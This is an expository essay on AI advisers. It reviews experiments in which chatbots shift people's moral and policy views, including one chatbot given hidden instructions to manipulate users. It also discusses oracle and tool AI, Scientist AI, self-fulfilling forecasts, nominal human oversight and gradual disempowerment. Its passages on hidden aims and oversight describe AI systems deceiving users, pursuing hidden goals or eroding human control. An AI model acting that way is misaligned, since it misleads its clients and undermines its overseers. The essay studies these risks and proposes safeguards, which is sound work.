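A model can also move the people it advises towards moral views they did not already hold. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on overall well-being, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers on GPT-4o, one for each view. In their first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers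 and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more.

The researchers scored utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act does not, so it is wrong on both utilitarian and deontological grounds. If a person rejects a share i of the acts in the first half and a share c in the second, her utilitarian score is U = c − i and her deontological score is D = i / (1 − U). Someone who rejects five of the ten acts in the first half and nine of the ten in the second scores 0.4 for U and about 0.83 for D.

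Before the conversations, the two groups hardly differed. Immediately afterwards, each group had moved towards its adviser's view, and the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but participants had discussed the same 20 dilemmas the researchers tested them on, so some may have remembered the adviser's verdict on each case without adopting the principle behind it.

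Researchers addressed part of this worry in a second experiment by asking 274 Americans about 11 new policies the advisers had never mentioned. People who had talked to the deontological adviser had higher deontological scores than a control group, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The policies ranged from abortion rights to firearm restrictions and compulsory military service, so the pattern looks more like reluctance to approve anything new than a move to the left or right. The utilitarian adviser raised utilitarian scores but had no such indirect effect on policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the advisers but not the scores, so the link between scores and policy views is only a correlation, and people with higher scores might have opposed the policies for other reasons.

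In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues gave a chatbot hidden instructions to shift people's moral judgements. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Where it argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

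Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so this drift could explain the change in participants' ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. Participants found the chatbot no more persuasive or likeable than a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like the person.

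Some people may be easier to persuade than others. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people whether it was right to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answer. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement when the killing involved pulling a switch, and 37 per cent when it involved pushing a man off a footbridge. In the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to accept the counterargument. People who had low confidence in their first answer were more likely to change it, but trust in AI did not predict who would. Everyone saw a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answers only because they were asked twice.

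### Persuasion by volume

AI can now persuade people more effectively than human experts can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

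| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
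| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were.

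The number of accurate claims explained less, at 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An adviser that overwhelms its client with claims can therefore leave her feeling well informed when she isn't.

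In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The money probably did some good, and a donor may be glad to have given it. But the AI and the canvassers both served the charity, and the participants had not asked for help deciding.

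Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect, though nobody knows what happens when someone consults the same adviser every day for years.

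These systems were following instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser would not have. But someone who asks an AI about a pension or a political party normally can't see its standing instructions, so she may not know whether it is helping her decide or working towards a conclusion a business chose in advance.

### Dependence and loss of skill

Regular use of an adviser may also change where people turn for help. In their five-day experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt consulting other people. Participants whose chatbot had no information about them, or remembered only earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Those whose chatbot had a summary of their questionnaire answers did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using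 so much personal data may have made this chatbot seem more obviously a machine, and so a less natural replacement for a friend.

Participants in all three groups also became more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of spending five days thinking about one's relationships. It also found little evidence that personalization makes people gullible. In a test of overreliance, participants with personalized chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did, although those whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones.

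Someone can depend on an adviser every day and still be able to decide without it, just as many people who use calculators can still multiply. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to measure how well people decide before they get the adviser and again after they lose access to it. Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes, not the ability to handle a relationship unaided. The clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi seemed to learn from their checking tool, but they still had it, so the evidence doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

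An adviser's effect on a client's skill may depend on what it leaves the client to do. The debaters in the persuasion experiments practised the skill themselves, and after coaching they made 54 per cent more checkable claims. They had picked up part of the AI's method, though they did not become significantly more persuasive. A client who asks a model to settle each quarrel gets less practice at imagining how the other person feels, and a flattering model rarely prompts her to try. This could weaken her judgement over the years, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

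### When people resist and when they want to change

People seldom adopt badly justified moral advice from an AI, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). Landes and colleagues also found that, in everyday dilemmas, people trusted human advisers more than language models, but the language models persuaded them just as much.

In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, justifications seemed to matter less. Participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The two results are compatible if people use reasons mainly to reject advice. A bad argument may put them off, while advice without an argument gives them nothing to object to. This would protect clients against advisers that argue badly, but not against confident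 ones that keep their explanations short.

People also sometimes want an adviser to challenge them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants favoured the adviser that argued from their values for the opposite choice. When they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that agreed with both their values and their choice. People may welcome a challenge to a plan more readily than criticism of something they have done, which could explain why flattery was popular in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Those participants were hearing about their own misconduct, while Park and colleagues' participants were considering dilemmas in which they had done nothing wrong.

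A client may have good reason to ask a machine to challenge their views. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, business students and ethics experts considered a language model's ethical advice as valuable as a human expert's. If a manager asks for the best case against dismissing an employee, and the answer changes her mind, the adviser has done what she asked. A rule against changing a client's values would forbid this and leave people stuck with the views they started with.

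### Telling advice from manipulation

A test of manipulation has to separate good ways of changing someone's mind from bad ones. One possible test is disclosure, which requires the adviser to be open about what it is and what it is trying to do.

Identifying the adviser as an AI has little effect on its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the "AI" reply less, but flattery in the replies distorted their judgement just as much. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets who were advised to minimize deaths moved towards that advice by a similar amount whether it came from a robot or a human. In *A moral Turing test*, however, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed were written by a human, whatever the true source, though they may have guessed "human" because they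 already agreed.

Disclosing the aim is more demanding. Teng and colleagues' chatbot would have had to tell people that it was trying to make them judge an act less harshly, and they could then have discounted its arguments. Even this may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite an explicit warning, and a model could warn users that it tends to flatter them and still do so. Disclosure is still a fair minimum requirement, because an adviser whose influence depends on hiding its aim is exploiting the client's ignorance.

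Another test is whether the client endorses the change on reflection. This respects her authority over her own life, but she would be judging the change by her changed values. The woman who moved for her career will approve of her new priorities because she now holds them. For the same reason, it matters little that the effects lasted two weeks, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments. The persistence does suggest that participants weren't just being polite, but the effects of successful manipulation would last too.

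Asking the client beforehand avoids some of this circularity. Anderson and colleagues propose letting clients choose whether the model carries out their requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them as a coach would. The coach would have to justify its objections, and the client could overrule it. A client who chooses the coach agrees to have her views tested, but not to every view she might end up with. Some people would also never ask for the conversation they most need. For example, a man who grew up with a prejudice may refuse to discuss it, and later be grateful to someone who raised it anyway.

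The most promising test is whether the adviser influences people by giving them reasons. If it points out that the woman's parents are healthy and have friends nearby, it gives her a relevant reason to go. If it praises her ambition, it may sway her just as much without giving her one. Researchers can test this by varying the quality of the arguments. If good and bad arguments change minds equally often, people are responding to something else. By this standard, the experiments by Landes and colleagues are encouraging, but the persuasion experiments are not, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of view.

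An adviser can mislead people with true and relevant claims by choosing them selectively. Lyu and colleagues' two advisers moved people in opposite directions on the same dilemmas, each drawing on principles that philosophers would recognize. Each participant heard only one side of a dispute that philosophers have not settled. The test must therefore also consider which reasons an adviser leaves out. A researcher could do this by letting participants hear an equally well-argued case for the other side before measuring their views. If the first adviser's effect disappears, it probably depended on what that adviser left out.

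A client can run a rough version herself. Before acting on advice that has changed her priorities, the woman considering the move could open a new conversation, describe her situation without revealing which way she is leaning, and ask for the strongest case for each choice. She should also check the facts that matter most to her decision, since feeling well informed doesn't mean the claims are true. If she still wants to go, she has better grounds for treating the change in her priorities as her own. She may find these checks hard to do once she relies on an adviser that agrees with her.

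## Whether an AI system stays an adviser as it becomes more capable

A client can check an AI adviser's facts and ask it for the opposing case, but both checks get harder as the system comes to know more than she does. A very capable system might also develop aims of its own and choose its answers to further them. Even if it doesn't, people may hand it more and more decisions because it makes them well. Most proposals for keeping such a system an adviser address the danger of hidden aims, and the simplest is to build a system that can only answer questions.

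### Oracles and tools

An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling one that might be far more intelligent than people. Its developers would train it to give correct or useful answers, and would rely for safety on denying it any other way to act. This limits what the system can do, but it doesn't stop the system from having aims, and its answers also affect the world. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists difficulties that Bostrom raised later. For example, an oracle scored on correct answers could steer people towards easy questions. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

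Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this debate had overlooked how ordinary software works. Google Maps scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It doesn't act to maximize anything, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed that advanced AI could work the same way, as a "tool". A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. For example, a landlord's tool might report that raising rents by 10 per cent would bring in the most money and probably drive out two tenants. An agent would go on to send the tenants notice of the increase.

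Karnofsky's safeguard is for the programmers to leave out the instruction to act, so it is part of the program rather than its training. He thought they could do this whenever calculating and acting were separate steps, as he suspected they would be in any intelligent system. He also valued the chance to correct mistakes. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if a team released an immensely powerful agent on the strength of a proof that its goals were good, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the proof.

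Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the summary is harder to make safe than it sounds, because the program needs some rule for choosing what to tell the user. If the rule favours whatever leads to the best outcome, the system may say something false because believing it will make the user act well. A rule that rewards accurate predictions can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain, and the patient's despair makes the answer true.

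Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the summary. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn may be a search through billions of positions, and a biologist may be unable to confirm that a proposed protein will fold as predicted. He argued that a safe tool would require much the same expertise as a safe agent, but he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain or that tools were a bad idea.

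His objection is stronger for language models than for Google Maps, which can score routes in one step and draw the map in another. A language model uses the same network to reach its conclusion and to explain it, and training on human ratings has pushed that network towards wording that people like. So even a model with no hidden aims doesn't meet Karnofsky's condition that no part of the system works towards a particular reaction from the user.

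Karnofsky once guessed that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about AI. He withdrew that guess in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), though he didn't say that tools would fail.

### Why people may choose agents anyway

A safe tool protects people only if they keep using it as a tool. Karnofsky expected that AI would normally be used this way, because nearly all the software he knew was. Yudkowsky answered that Karnofsky was thinking only of the software people notice. Computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. In his view, programmers involve a person when the person's contribution is worth the effort and delay, which it usually isn't.

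Branwen develops this into an economic argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If human review takes up a share s of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times as fast. Suppose a loan application takes an hour, and an officer's review takes half of that. Even a perfect AI system can at most double the lender's speed if the officer still reviews each application, and as the AI improves, her review makes up a larger share of the remaining delay.

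Chess is an example of how the human role in making decisions can shrink. Branwen describes how grandmasters playing with computers at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, which still helped them win. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Chess players could see when their own moves had become a handicap because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a family deciding where to live has no such clear result to judge by.

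Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. A farm adviser that can order a soil test from the field it is least sure about will learn more than one that has only the samples the farmer sends. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, and a client who wants to stay in control has a reason to accept a somewhat worse adviser.

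One reply to the argument about intelligence is that much of a language model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action, so a developer can add the parts that act later or leave them out. But training a model only to predict text doesn't guarantee that it lacks agency. Branwen thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, could play the part of an agent.

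An AI system that gives honest advice might even recommend that the client let it act on their behalf. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all the client's resources, and that the AI itself is one of the most valuable. For example, a landlord who asks for the cheapest way to manage 20 flats may be advised to let the system manage them. If the landlord follows this advice, which could be correct, the system will stop being an adviser.

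Karnofsky thought that anyone who built agents to gain power over their rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. So far the market has moved toward agents, as Branwen expected, and the leading companies now work openly on agents that can plan and act across almost every kind of task. Branwen allows that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop this shift.

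### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a system that has no aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen.

Developers would train Scientist AI to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Suppose the training data include a seller's claim that a house has no damp. A language model learns that sellers write such sentences, and may write one itself when asked to describe a house. Scientist AI would treat the claim as an event with several possible explanations, such as that the house is dry or that the seller wants a quick sale. It would weigh these and give a probability that the house is damp.

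The training objective is the reason to expect no hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues fix it independently of anything the system does in the world, and design it to have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. A system that reached this solution could not slant its answers for the sake of their effects. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to this solution, in contrast to evidence that current models become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computing power.

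Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with today's assistants, arguing that training a model to please people makes it sensitive to the consequences of its own words. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which comes in degrees. They want to increase intelligence while restricting goals and means. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed in June with a mathematical treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

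Real training only approximates the best solution, and the remaining errors would make the adviser less accurate if they were random but dangerous if they served some purpose. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument is reassuring only if training doesn't favour such predictors. It might, because people with aims wrote most of the text that the system would learn from, and imitating them may be an easy shortcut to fairly good predictions.

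Critics mentioned in the summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Bengio (2026) doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice. They also think it may come too late to matter, since the most capable models are improving fast and are expensive to match.

Even a predictor without aims might not remain an adviser. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. People would set the acceptable level of risk, but the system would then make each decision without asking them. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio also believes he can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This answers the complaint that customers want agents, and if it works, it may be a safer way to build them. It would also make the best-known plan for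 a system that only answers questions partly a plan for building agents.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A predictor with no aims can still change the world, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank publishes a forecast of the share of its depositors, p, who will withdraw their savings this week. A tenth of them need their money anyway, and the forecast frightens others, so that the actual share is

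0.1 + 0.8p

If the bank publishes nothing, 10 per cent withdraw. The table shows what happens if it publishes a forecast.

| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 30% | 34% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 66% | 4 |

An accurate forecast has to satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so the only accurate forecast is p = 0.5. That forecast leads to five times as many withdrawals as there would have been without a forecast.

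This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a simple program might forecast each week whatever happened the week before. If it starts at 10 per cent, it then publishes 18, 24.4 and 29.5 per cent, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 50 per cent each week. Its record would show its forecasts becoming more accurate during the same weeks that they were emptying the bank.

More than one forecast may be accurate when the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose an AI system publicly forecasts the share of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, depositors ignore it and 5 per cent withdraw. If it is higher, they panic and 80 per cent withdraw. Forecasts of 5 and 80 per cent would both be exactly right, so training that rewards only accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer the harmless one.

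Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or affects nothing else. For the original bank, the answer would be 10 per cent, and the system would gain nothing by causing a panic. But the answer is true only of the imagined world, and if the bank publishes it, 18 per cent of depositors withdraw. The method works best for a client who can use the forecast privately, such as a manager deciding how much cash to hold.

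A manager who is thinking of publishing needs a different answer. She could ask what would happen under each option, and the system would reply 18 per cent if she published 10 per cent, 50 per cent if she published 50 per cent, and 10 per cent if she published nothing. The system then describes the results of each choice, and she makes the choice. Her interests may not match her depositors'. If the bank really is weak, publishing nothing protects the bank, but its customers lose the chance to get their money out.

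Bengio and colleagues would also have a second copy of the system withhold any forecast that would influence events in unacceptable ways, such as by swinging an election. This can fail if people notice that a forecast is missing. For example, depositors who are used to getting one every Monday may assume the worst when it doesn't appear.

Advice can also fail when too many people follow it. A navigation app may correctly tell one driver that a back street will save five minutes, but if it tells thousands, the street jams. Branwen mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut makes everyone's journey slower even though each driver takes the quickest route available. He notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. Minimizing each driver's travel time also ignores the interests of the back street's residents, who didn't ask for the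 advice.

### Deciding in name only

People can keep the formal right to decide while an AI system makes nearly all the decisions in practice. This can happen simply because the system produces more recommendations than people can check. Suppose a loan officer has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes six minutes. She can check 80 and has to approve the other 320 unchecked. If a faster system produces 4,000 a day, she can check only one in 50, even though she still formally approves every loan.

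The lender could hire more officers to deal with volume, but that doesn't help when decisions have to be fast. Trading programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and Branwen points out that no profitable firm in that business can have people approve many trades. When a program goes wrong, staff may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount, a danger Wiener warned of in 1960.

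Even a reviewer with enough time may stop checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. People may also lose the ability to check. Research on pilots suggests that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills a supervisor most needs.

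The evidence from medicine is less clear. In one study, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. The average number of growths found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

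A lender's reviewer who approves almost all of an AI system's recommendations may still have real control, because a careful reviewer working with an excellent system would do the same. A better test than her approval rate is to add some recommendations known to be wrong to her queue and count how many she stops. If she catches 18 out of 20, she is still exercising judgement, but if she catches only two, the lender should stop describing its process as human review.

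Competition makes these problems harder to fix. If one lender answers in a minute and another takes a day because its staff read every application, borrowers will tend to choose the faster lender. The slower lender can either cut its checks or lose customers, and it may cut the checks without deciding that they are unnecessary. As the AI becomes more accurate, the checks also become harder to justify on accuracy alone.

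AI companies are making a similar change in their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, so they remained formally in charge. On the scale devised by Feng and colleagues, such work would be closer to the level at which the AI leads and consults the human than to the level at which it only makes suggestions. But Anthropic was reporting on itself, and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how closely the supervisors checked the work or how often they changed its direction, so it can't show whether their control was real or nominal.

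### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, applies this concern to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes power. Companies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. For example, employees who object to their company's actions can strike, and the company has to listen because it can't operate without them. If AI systems do the work, a strike has little effect on the company.

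Kulveit and colleagues argue that each organization that replaces people with cheaper and better AI gains a competitive advantage, so others follow. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them, and wages, votes and consumer choices have less influence. People can normally use politics to correct an economy that stops serving them, or public debate to correct their politics. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken human influence in all of these areas at about the same time, making each less able to correct the others. They think this loss of influence could become permanent.

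When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found this kind of failure implausible if developers can, without much extra cost, make each system follow the intentions of the people it serves. There is a good case for his view, because people with loyal and very capable advisers could ask them whether they were losing influence and what to do about it, and would probably get better warnings than any earlier society has had.

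Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems loyal is not enough. A loyal adviser might correctly tell a careful lender that the whole industry is giving up human judgement, and that the lender will go bankrupt if it refuses to do the same. Good advice to each client would help only if the clients could then agree on a common rule and enforce it. Their advisers could help draft the rule but could not impose it.

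People can also keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, own property and receive incomes that the law protects. If people own the AI systems, and governments tax and share out what the systems produce, everyone might live somewhat as pensioners do now. But pensioners are safe partly because younger workers expect to retire one day and want the same protection. An institution run mostly by AI systems would lack this reason to protect people.

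*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that human work is shifting towards checking and oversight in experiments, but that this shift is barely visible in labour-market data so far. The labour-market data is weak evidence against a prediction about much more capable systems, but it suggests there is still time to measure how much influence people have over particular decisions, for instance by planting errors for reviewers to find, and to repeat the measurement as organizations hand more work to AI.

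## Conflicts of interest between the client, the developer and everyone else

People can keep full control of a decision and still base it on advice designed to benefit someone else. A human adviser with divided loyalties typically has an employer to please or a commission to earn. A language model's advice may reflect the interests of its developer, the business that built a product on it and an advertiser.

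### Four parties

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims or values it is supposed to pursue. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat it as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. On their account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at the expense of another. Here the user is the client, and society includes everyone else whom the advice affects. A system might favour itself if it had aims of its own, but the conflicts in the table, whose examples are invented, are between people and can arise without such aims.

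| Who gains | Who loses | Example of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Society | The adviser tells a parent how to use a relative's address to get a place at a crowded school, and another child loses it |
| Developer | Client | The adviser recommends the developer's paid service when a free one would do |
| Developer | Society | Asked about a proposed law on AI safety, the adviser plays down the dangers that the law would reduce |
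| Society | Client | The adviser doesn't mention an expensive treatment that a patient is entitled to, because the health service is short of money |
| Client | Developer | The adviser tells a subscriber that a cheaper rival would suit her just as well |

Gabriel and Keeling treat the last case differently. It might leave the developer without a sustainable business, but they doubt this makes the system ethically worse.

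Much depends on what counts as "disproportionately", since good advice to a job applicant slightly harms everyone else who wants the job, and hardly anyone objects to that. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", and would let a fair process of public deliberation decide how loyal that is. They also point out that some conflicts shouldn't be settled by weighing interests. For example, a client's neighbour has a right to keep her illness private, however curious the client is.

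Their account does not treat businesses that build products on a model as a separate party, although these businesses' standing instructions to the model cause many of the conflicts researchers have tested. For example, a travel site may tell the model to favour certain airlines without the developer knowing.

### What bias does to information

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a precise account of how an adviser's bias affects what a client can learn. Suppose a homeowner asks a roofing company's AI system what share of her roof to replace. The system can work out the right share, m, from photographs. She can't, and beforehand she considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. She wants to replace exactly m, but the company wants her to replace m + b and has designed the system to serve that aim. Each side's loss is the square of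 the distance between the share she replaces and the share that side wants.

If b is 0.1, she can't rely on an exact figure. If she did, the system would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, but the system would then gain by exaggerating more, and she would have to subtract more. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in effect, an adviser in this position can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

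With a bias of 0.1, the system can tell her whether the right share is below or above 0.3. Her best choice is then the middle of the range she is given, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the right share is exactly 0.3, the company would like her to replace 0.4 of the roof, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing from a lie. If the right share is 0.25, the company would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so the honest answer also suits the company best.

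The same condition has to hold at every boundary between two ranges, and it makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the first has length L, their lengths add up to

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L must be more than zero, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At a bias of 0.05, the system can credibly report at most three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. At 0.25, not even two ranges are possible, so nothing the system reports can inform her. These are upper limits, because she might ignore the system whatever its bias, and it would then have no reason to report anything useful.

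The model assumes that the client knows the bias. If she doesn't, and takes every figure at face value, the system can report m + b (or 1, the whole roof, if m + b is larger). The table compares her typical error (the square root of her average squared error) in the two cases, assuming that a client who knows the bias gets as many credible messages as possible.

| Bias (b) | Most credible messages | Her typical error if she knows the bias | Her typical error if she believes every figure |
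|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The trusting client makes smaller errors than the wary client until the bias reaches about a third, because she gets a precise figure that is somewhat too high, while the wary client gets only a rough range. But the trusting client's errors all benefit the company, so it has a reason to keep its bias hidden and to increase it.

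Once the client knows the bias, the company gains nothing from it, because her choices are right on average and she buys no extra roofing. Both sides lose from the vagueness of the advice. The company would do better if it could prove that its system reports honestly, for example by letting an outside auditor inspect its instructions. Honest advisers have the same problem if clients know that some systems are biased but can't tell which, since a sensible client will discount advice from all of them.

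The model covers only claims the client can't check. But a homeowner can ask a second roofer, or ask the system to mark the damaged tiles on the photographs, and either would limit how much the company could exaggerate.

### Advertising in chat assistants

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that the company promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and not let them influence the answers. It also promised to keep them away from minors and from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday.

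Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October OpenAI was extending ads to 89 countries in total. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and in August the company said it was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. The ads were therefore earning less than a dollar a year per weekly user, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to seek more ad revenue.

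Companies differ in how they handle advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google shows ads around and sometimes within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft shows ads in some of Copilot's search answers. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no ads or unsolicited product placements, and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

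OpenAI argues that ads pay for free and cheap access. Only its free plan and cheapest subscription carry ads, but most users are on one of the two. The Decoder cites an estimate from early 2025 that about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid anything. People who can't afford a better plan therefore get the adviser with the greatest conflict of interest, though they may still be better off than with no adviser.

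Placing ads below the answer removes the most obvious conflict, but advertising also changes which conversations are profitable. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the computing power each extra conversation uses and earns nothing more until the client renews. With ads, an extra conversation can bring in money. Suppose someone asks whether to repair a dishwasher or replace it. Advice to repair it may end the conversation, while a comparison of new machines may lead to five more messages, each with room for an ad. If the developer chooses between versions of its model by how long people keep talking, it will tend to favour the version that starts comparing machines, even if no advertiser has influenced any answer.

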